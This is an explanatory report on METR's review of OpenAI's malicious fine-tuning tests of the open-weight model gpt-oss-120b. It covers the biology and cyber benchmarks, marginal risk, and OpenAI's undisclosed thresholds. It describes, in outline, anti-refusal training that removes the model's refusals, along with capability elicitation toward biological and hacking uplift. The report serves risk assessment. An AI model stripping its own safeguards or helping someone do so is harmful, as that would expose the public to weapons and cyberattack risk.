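# METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b

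## The model, the reviewer and what was reviewed

gpt-oss-120b is a large language model that the AI company OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 with open weights, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and train them further. Before the release, OpenAI ran experiments to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method of those experiments at OpenAI's request and recommended changes.

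METR reviewed OpenAI's procedure for judging whether an attacker could push gpt-oss-120b past the danger levels in OpenAI's own safety policy. The procedure was to fine-tune the model (train the finished model further, to change its behaviour or add skills) and test the result. The experiments covered two fields, with biology and chemistry treated as one field and cybersecurity as the other. METR did not test the model or clear it. METR (2025) wrote that it "did not attempt a holistic assessment of the model's overall capabilities" and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

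### The model

OpenAI published two models that day, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The experiments concerned the larger one, "gpt-oss" for short. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks four of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the parameters at 4.25 bits each, which brings the download to about 61 gigabytes and lets the model run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a kind that cloud companies rent out by the hour. The Apache 2.0 licence allows people to modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

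gpt-oss handles only text. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI trained it to browse the web and run Python code as it works. On OpenAI's benchmarks it comes near o4-mini, a closed reasoning model that the company had released in April 2025. At the highest reasoning setting it scored 80.1% on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 81.4% for o4-mini, and 62.4% against 68.1% on a test of fixing real software problems. On realistic health conversations it did better than o4-mini, 57.6% to 50.1%. It was weaker at recalling facts without a search tool: it answered 16.8% of short factual questions correctly, against 23.4%. The closeness to o4-mini turned out to matter for the review, because OpenAI had first tried its fine-tuning method on o4-mini, and the preliminary results that METR received came from there.

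### Why open weights need a worst-case test

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, banning accounts, and fixing weaknesses. With open weights, the company can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines, and its fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. The model still refuses harmful requests, but further training can remove those refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model past its refusals or optimise it directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. People had already fine-tuned other open models past their refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, points to publicly available "uncensored" versions of many existing open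 models.

Testing only the version that the developer releases can therefore mislead in two ways. First, a model that does badly on questions about handling pathogens may lack the knowledge or may be declining to share it, and the score alone doesn't show which. This difference matters much more for an open model than for a hosted one, where refusal is a safeguard that the company can defend. Second, an attacker can add skills that the released version of an open model never had, for example by training it on laboratory protocols or hacking exercises. Filtering the original training data helps somewhat. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data for gpt-oss so that there was less for an attacker to uncover, but an attacker with suitable data could try to put some of it back.

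In response, OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might, then tested the result. It called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and did not release the retrained versions.

OpenAI's safety policy treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it, because the techniques keep improving. Testing before release cannot remove this uncertainty. If a new technique makes a hosted model more dangerous, the company can test again and tighten access. Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, an estimate made in the summer of 2025 had to be good enough for as long as people might download them.

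### The danger levels, and who applies them

That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the version in force at the release dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The experiments on gpt-oss concerned the High threshold.

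| Category | What a model at the High level could do | Which versions of gpt-oss OpenAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat | Default and maliciously fine-tuned |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Default and maliciously fine-tuned |
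| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Default only |

OpenAI left the third category out of the fine-tuning experiments because it saw a plausible chance of reaching High only in the other two.

In the biological threshold, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, such as a biology graduate. The threshold covers known threats; helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one falls under Critical. The help must also be counterfactual, so it doesn't count if the novice could have got as far with a 2021 search engine and a library. Testing this directly would mean having novices try to make weapons, so OpenAI uses stand-ins, such as questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model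 may have reached the level. The reliability of the results depends largely on how well the stand-ins track the help a model could give a novice and how hard the testers tried to get a high score, and a reviewer of the method can help with both.

A model at High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it outside the company. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against malicious users are mainly refusals, monitoring of use and restricting access to trusted people, and it is hard to see how any of these would work for weights that anyone can download. A finding of High would therefore probably have nearly ruled out the release. The policy has one exception, under the heading of marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what already available models make possible). If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI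 may relax its own requirements, provided that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High, so it didn't need the exception.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reached this conclusion. It reads the test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs more study, and advises on safeguards. It has no formula for this decision, which rests on test scores and on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", including how far the group trusts the tests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release and may do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review such decisions, and the full board can reverse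 them. METR could influence the evidence through its recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, but it had no say in the conclusion.

These are the rules as they stood in 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. gpt-oss came much earlier, when the open question was whether a model could be trained up to the High threshold.

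### METR, and what a methodology review is

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In the past it has mostly measured what these agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

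METR usually runs the tests itself. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports, which go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and METR produced most of them in partnership with the developer. One, on OpenAI's GPT-5, appeared on 7 August 2025, two days after the release of gpt-oss. There is no such report on gpt-oss. METR did measure the model's capabilities, as METR (2025) noted in a progress report that November, but not as part of the review. The review also fell outside METR's specialty, autonomous ability, which is closest to the self-improvement category that OpenAI had left out of the fine-tuning. On biology and cybersecurity, METR could mainly offer experience in getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

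METR calls this kind of work a "methodology review", a term it borrowed from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published the day before gpt-oss came out, defines a methodology review as an examination of whether a developer's tests measure what the developer says they measure and give meaningful evidence about the model. Without rerunning the tests, the reviewer asks whether each one captures an ability that leads to harm, whether the set of tests leaves gaps, and whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusions. One of the Forum's examples is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. A reviewer would ask whether success there shows real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles.

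Such a review is most useful early, while the developer can still change the design, and it stays within the developer's framework. The Forum acknowledges that its main weakness is that a reviewer who works from documents can't catch faults that appear only when the tests run. If a scoring script marks correct answers as wrong, for example, the design will still look fine on paper. METR was in a slightly better position because OpenAI gave it transcripts of test runs, but they were runs of o4-mini. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had engaged outside experts to "review and validate" its method, while METR claimed only to have reviewed it.

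SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, commented on the method and also ran its own evaluations of gpt-oss, including benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual attempts to get dangerous help from the model. These evaluations provide evidence about the model that does not depend on OpenAI having run its own tests properly.

An outsider can also judge the developer's conclusion by following the whole argument from test results to the decision to deploy, which the Forum calls a holistic review. METR's nearest examples concern another company, Anthropic. Five days after its post on gpt-oss, METR (2025) published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed with a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims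 weak. That May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that a model might automate research and development in some field with catastrophic results. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. A reviewer can evidently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, so approval of one is little evidence of approval of the other. These reviews judged claims about risk, not whether Anthropic should release a model, and METR gave neither kind of verdict on gpt-oss.

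### The order of events

METR gave its advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss that took account of it. The sequence was as follows.

1. OpenAI sent METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The other reviewers were SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang.
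2. The reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications, and METR then submitted its recommendations.
3. OpenAI carried out malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss in light of the advice, using a near-final version of the model, and told METR which recommendations it had adopted.
4. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning.
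5. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights, together with the model card and the paper.
6. METR checked the published paper against its recommendations, and on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release, it published its own account.

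## OpenAI's test of what a malicious user could train the model to do

OpenAI's researchers trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared its performance with that of human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3 and rival open models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the training improved the model a good deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. The retrained model performed below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests.

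OpenAI chose o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below the High level in both fields. OpenAI thought o3 was well below that level in cybersecurity, but METR describes it as close to the threshold in biology, where OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in July 2025. A biology result slightly below o3's is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### The assumed attacker and the training

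Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but lacked the expertise and computing power to build such a model from scratch.

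The assumption about computing power is a bit shaky. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), put the cost of renting that time at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. That is also a seven-figure sum, so the assumed attacker lacks data and know-how rather than computing power. The experiment did not cover better-resourced actors, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

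In the first stage, anti-refusal training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general benchmarks did not drop. The researchers had to adjust the training settings only slightly, so the model's refusals would probably not delay a capable attacker for long.

In the second stage, OpenAI trained one model for biology and another for cybersecurity, rewarding each for success at tasks in its field. It used the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models, which is probably better than what most attackers have. But gpt-oss had already had extensive training of this kind before release, so OpenAI expected gains in specific skills but not in general ability. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment exactly.

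### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised the scores of earlier OpenAI models on biological risk tests. The training data included public and internal question sets in biology and chemistry, web research tasks, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. Assembling some of this material takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

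They then ran four tests of their own. Most are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold up someone trying to make a biological weapon.

| Test | What the model must do | Human yardstick | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above the yardstick | Worse |
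| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that people outside the field would find obscure | 80% (expert consensus); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%; median expert 42% | 28.2% | Worse (o3: 39.2%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 25.7% | Worse (o3: 32.2%) |

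The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After the fine-tuning it beat the experts.

The case that gpt-oss is below High in biology rests mostly on the two protocol tests. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each describing a common published procedure with a serious error in it and the failed result. The test-taker has to explain how to fix the procedure. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but OpenAI made them open-ended, which is harder and closer to real work. It also collected scores from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and blocked websites where a browsing model might find the original protocol.

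Published protocols may be in a model's training data, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. The errors in its questions concern hands-on steps that written instructions tend to leave out. The benchmark has 52 protocols with three questions each, and 12 other PhD experts answered one question per protocol to provide human scores.

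OpenAI describes the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA differently in two documents. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while OpenAI calls it the "consensus" baseline in the model card. The label doesn't affect the ProtocolQA result, since gpt-oss fell well short of even the median expert. It would matter a lot for the tacit knowledge test, where gpt-oss beat the 80th-percentile expert but scored below the consensus (the experts' most common answers). To judge whether a model has reached "expert level", readers need to know which baseline the developer chose, and preferably that the choice was made beforehand.

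The shortfall on TroubleshootingBench is less certain than the one on ProtocolQA. The gap of eleven points amounts to five or six of the 52 questions, and with only 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on one or two people's scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their margins of error are several points wide.

The researchers also asked many copies of the model the same question and took the most popular answer, which did not improve results. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's original training data. To test the effect of this, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, after giving both the same anti-refusal training. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The reduction apparently did little for safety, so an attacker may gain little by putting ordinary biology text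 back. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if an attacker restored the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out entirely, and Wallace and colleagues list this among the things that might produce further gains.

#### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also ran four automated tests with SecureBio. They cover troubleshooting in virology, work with particular human pathogens, general molecular biology methods, and knowledge that only a few top experts have. The fine-tuned model did better relative to o3 on these tests than on OpenAI's own. Wallace and colleagues report that the two models performed similarly on average, and that gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

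In the model card, OpenAI instead wrote that SecureBio had found gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both summaries can be true, because the model card's also covers SecureBio's design tasks, its tests of the model as an agent and its experts' manual probing. But the model card does not mention that the model roughly matched o3 on the question sets. The claim in the paper's abstract that fine-tuned gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 holds for OpenAI's internal biology tests taken together, but not for SecureBio's four.

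Some outside readers found the biology evidence good but not decisive. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the evaluations but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. Wallace and colleagues also describe their data as relatively small and incomplete, concede that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability, and say the paper does not aim to settle the risk level. "Worst case" in the title is best read as the worst that a strong team managed in mid-2025.

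### Cybersecurity

The researchers trained the cybersecurity model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles of high-school, college or unclassified difficulty, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model worked in a contained environment with standard security tools and a web browser. Because people post solutions to such puzzles online, the researchers blocked the sites that carried them, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

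The training raised the professional score by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the result 3 percentage points below o3's. OpenAI also used five simulated networks in which a model must carry out a complete break-in over several steps. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some success when given a rough plan, but the model card reports none.

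Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for these tests but expected that a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the puzzles. They argue that success would not have proved High capability, but that failure is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. This seems right for autonomous attacks, but failure is weaker evidence about a skilled person using the model for parts of an attack.

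Anti-refusal training and browsing, which had helped most in biology, were of little use here. gpt-oss had never refused the puzzles, so there were no refusals to train away. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or dropping a promising approach too early, which training on more puzzles is unlikely to fix.

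Better supporting software might raise the model's scores. Wallace and colleagues gave it only basic tools, and they acknowledge that other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress and divide the job among several agents. They did try two alternatives, training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3 and having it propose several next steps and pick the best, but neither gained more than four points. The data covered cryptography puzzles well but included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

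#### What retries could add

An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the puzzle scores:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{a}}\right)$$

Here pass@k is the percentage of puzzles that the model solves at least once in *k* tries, *p* is the chance of success on a single try, and *a* reflects how independent the tries are. If they are fully independent, *a* is 1 and the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1−*p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1−*p*)^*k*. In practice a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, so an *a* below 1 counts *k* tries as only *k*^*a* independent ones.

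The number of tries an attacker needs depends heavily on *a*, as an invented example shows. Suppose a single try succeeds 10% of the time. A 75% chance of at least one success takes about 13.2 independent tries, so an attacker needs 14 if *a* = 1. If *a* = 0.5, the attacker needs 13.2 squared, or about 174.

For the professional puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75%. They thought that this many noisy attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-resourced attacker could make them offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. The offline case matters more for an open model, because the attacker can run it on private machines where nobody counts the attempts.

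The 367 is a rough figure, and they call the method naive. OpenAI's standard procedure was 16 runs per puzzle, so if the curve comes from those runs, 367 is an extrapolation to more than 20 times as many tries. The formula also approaches 100% as tries increase for any *p* above zero, which assumes that no puzzle is beyond the model. If some are, the true number could be much higher. According to one of the paper's captions, reaching even 50% would take hundreds of tries, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate. Under the formula, 75% takes at least twice as many tries as 50%, so if 75% takes 367 tries, 50% takes at most about 184.

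### What the release added to existing open models

OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more than in its earlier releases because nobody can recall open weights. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, though often not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, both before and after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

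OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and gave it a browser but tested the rival models mostly unmodified, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found that removing the safeguards from two other families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, substantially raised their dangerous capabilities, and more so in the larger models. This supports the general point but only partly applies here, because OpenAI had already worked around the rivals' refusals on the long-form questions, and most of its other tests were too innocuous to provoke any. The rivals mainly lacked browsing and domain-specific training. Correcting the bias would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion, since stronger rivals would make the contribution of gpt-oss smaller.

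Mowshowitz pointed out, however, that gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and said one biology chart looked like "a potentially substantial jump". A cheaper model of the same ability may be more useful to an attacker who wants to retrain it or run it hundreds of times. Wallace and colleagues count only test scores towards marginal risk, and list ease of fine-tuning and use among the factors they left out.

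The comparison also depended on when OpenAI released the model. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open model available, and gpt-oss scored higher. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out in July 2025, partway through OpenAI's work, and the model card relies on them for its finding that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month earlier, the same scores would have looked like a larger advance over existing open models.

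The main weakness of judging a release by marginal risk is that each developer can point to the last release, go slightly further and become the baseline for the next one. After enough small steps, open models could reach OpenAI's High threshold without any single release having looked important. Wallace and colleagues concede this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did apply the High threshold as an absolute test, so its decision did not depend on the marginal argument alone. But the absolute test depends on how much weight to give o3's position below that threshold.

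Mowshowitz raised the same worry about repetition but thought it mattered less if other developers would release their models anyway, because OpenAI's release would not be the cause. Whether they would seems to be the main question, and test scores can't settle it. He quotes two other commentators who approved of the process. Steven Adler praised OpenAI for actually fine-tuning the model and for publishing which outside recommendations it had adopted. David Manheim, who generally opposes open releases of frontier models, thought it unlikely that gpt-oss was more useful to an attacker than what was already available, but added that existing models could already enable bioterrorism. If they can, it is not very reassuring that gpt-oss adds only a small risk.

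The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends by saying that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The later version, for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, instead ends its abstract with the belief that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The experiment measured only capabilities, not the consequences of releasing the model.

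The baseline has risen a lot since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its data end in autumn 2025, but as of December 2026 the best open models, which are now Chinese, are still only some months behind. They are therefore well ahead of o3, which dates from April 2025.

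Newer closed models may show what open models will be able to do. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full version of its virology test, and the model outscored every human expert who had taken it. The following month Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. If open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by about as much as they do in general ability, the 2025 scores of zero on simulated networks are no guide to what the models people can download now can do. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model towards certain tasks.

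## METR's recommendations and what OpenAI did with them

METR submitted 17 recommendations on these experiments and marked six as highly urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17, including five of the urgent ones. METR's other urgent request was for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, and OpenAI only partly met it. Without those criteria, outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of that level.

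### What the reviewers saw and what they could ask for

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written several studies of AI agents that attack software, worked mostly from documents OpenAI sent them. OpenAI also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. Because the early results came from o4-mini, METR could look for weaknesses in the design but could not see how well the training worked on gpt-oss. It relied on OpenAI's replies and the published paper to judge that.

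OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could propose. According to METR, a recommendation had to improve elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability in a test) or add tests, and it had to bear on catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to implement it within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That is enough time to rerun a benchmark or add training data, but not to watch novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help, which would be much closer to what the biological threshold describes. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for mitigations (ways to reduce the risk). METR suggested one low-priority mitigation, which OpenAI did not implement.

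OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) later explained why the company had asked for a review instead of independent testing. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to fine-tune on this scale, it argued, so an outsider's attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. That is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but a weaker one for not letting METR test the finished model, which takes far less equipment. SecureBio did test a fine-tuned version.

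### Why METR concentrated on ProtocolQA

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of fixing errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in biology, even though o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA was especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. If so, a flaw in the test, or a failure to train gpt-oss properly for it, could change the rating.

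The count of three out of four depends on the baseline. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI reported that o3, like the other models, beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus. By the consensus baseline, o3 would have passed only two of the four tests, and ProtocolQA would have stood out less. METR had to guess how important ProtocolQA was because OpenAI had not published a rule for combining the results.

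### The five urgent recommendations that OpenAI implemented

METR asked for more robustness checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. METR does not say what the fault was, but OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites, so models may have been finding answers online. OpenAI also checked that gpt-oss never refused a ProtocolQA question, and added TroubleshootingBench, the test built from unpublished protocols. The new benchmark was probably the most valuable result of the review, because OpenAI no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

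METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, because a low score might otherwise have meant only that the model lacked training on that kind of task. OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors, and gpt-oss still fell short of the experts, which makes the low score better evidence of a real limit. OpenAI might have done this anyway, since Wallace and colleagues say their early experiments had shown that protocol debugging was the skill furthest below expert level. In the model card, OpenAI describes the purpose as "to confirm no harmful uplift". That wording is odd, because the experiment was supposed to produce as much harmful uplift as possible.

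METR asked for "inference-time scaling plots", which show whether a model scores higher when it gets more computing power during the test, for example through repeated attempts. METR accepted a plot for one biology test, on tacit knowledge, where taking the most common of many answers did not help. Wallace and colleagues also plotted the effect of extra attempts on the professional hacking puzzles. But the biology plot is of little use for predicting the effect on ProtocolQA, where the answers are written explanations of what went wrong in an experiment. It is much harder to take a vote among those than among multiple-choice answers.

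METR also asked OpenAI to state what it assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of "low-resource actors". OpenAI described its assumed attacker in the paper, and METR counted the request as implemented. But that attacker has a seven-figure computing budget, which is low only compared with what a large AI company can spend. OpenAI left cost estimates for later work, so readers know roughly the most the attacker could spend, but not how much of the same result someone could get for a few thousand dollars.

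METR also asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published results for a version of gpt-oss that had received only the anti-refusal training. Readers can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from removing refusals and how much from the later training.

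OpenAI changed the experiment itself by repairing ProtocolQA, adding a new benchmark and using new training data. The other changes mostly affected what OpenAI reported. They make the paper easier to judge, but they could hardly have shown the model to be more dangerous.

### The dispute over thresholds

In its sixth urgent request, METR asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High and to explain its reasons for those criteria and for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI had asked METR to judge only whether the reasons were clear and whether OpenAI had gathered the evidence properly, not whether the reasons were valid.

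OpenAI answered the part about ProtocolQA by saying that the test measured an ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. On the criteria themselves, it told METR that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, and OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before the test so that nobody can change it after seeing the score. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

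Pre-registration reassures outsiders only if someone other than the developer can see what it registered and when. The exact rule could matter a lot here, because gpt-oss beat the experts on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, fell short on two and landed between the two baselines on tacit knowledge. Under a hypothetical rule that a model is High once it beats the experts on half of these tests, gpt-oss would be High only if the 80th-percentile baseline, rather than the consensus one, applied to tacit knowledge. If a model had to beat the experts on all four, gpt-oss would be below High with either baseline. METR could not tell which kind of rule OpenAI used, and neither can anyone else outside the company.

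OpenAI has published a partial answer. The model card gives the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an "indicative threshold" and calls ProtocolQA a "required component" of the assessment. "Required component" could mean that a model must do well on ProtocolQA to count as High, or only that OpenAI must run the test. On the first reading, the ProtocolQA score alone would have kept gpt-oss below High.

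OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still depart from them, provided that it explained why. This would leave room for judgment, which has some advantages over a fixed rule. For example, the early version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models, so a company that had bound itself to a score on that version might have reached the wrong conclusion.

METR would prefer that developers publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks, as OpenAI did here. As a compromise, it suggests that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. For example, OpenAI could have given METR the threshold for TroubleshootingBench in confidence before testing gpt-oss on it, and METR could then have confirmed that the threshold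 did not change.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR sorted its recommendations by type and urgency. Counting the request for criteria as not implemented, the results were as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent: implemented | Less urgent: implemented | All: implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
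| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI adopted most of METR's urgent recommendations but few of the others. It was much more willing to change how it elicited the model's capabilities than to add tests. METR's post describes only the urgent recommendations, so outsiders can't judge how much the others would have mattered.

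METR also wrote that OpenAI had reported incorporating 9 of the 17. The request for criteria may explain the difference, since OpenAI lists it as implemented and says that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". Alternatively, METR may have confused this number with one in the model card, which says that OpenAI acted on 9 urgent items from all the reviewers together and gives no separate figures for METR.

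The totals in the model card don't match METR's figures either. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all reviewers and said it had acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of which were urgent, leaves SecureBio and Kang with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones, which is impossible.

A single difference in labelling could explain the mismatch. OpenAI may have counted as urgent one adopted recommendation that METR had put in the lower group, which would give METR seven urgent items and the other reviewers five. If OpenAI then adopted nine of METR's recommendations, including all seven urgent ones, and two of the other reviewers' five urgent ones, it would have adopted 11 in total and 9 of the 12 urgent ones, as the model card states. This is a guess, and neither organisation has explained the mismatch.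 Later editing did not cause it, because the original model card of August 2025 gave the same totals. The card's appendix lists only ten adopted items, possibly because OpenAI merged two.

Four of those ten don't correspond to METR's urgent requests. OpenAI updated SecureBio's virology test to the final set of 322 questions and ran it in text-only form, which suits a model that can't process images. OpenAI also described its expert baselines more fully, checked with its own researchers that it was using the best training settings, and tried having the model choose among several next steps in the hacking tests. OpenAI doesn't say who suggested these changes.

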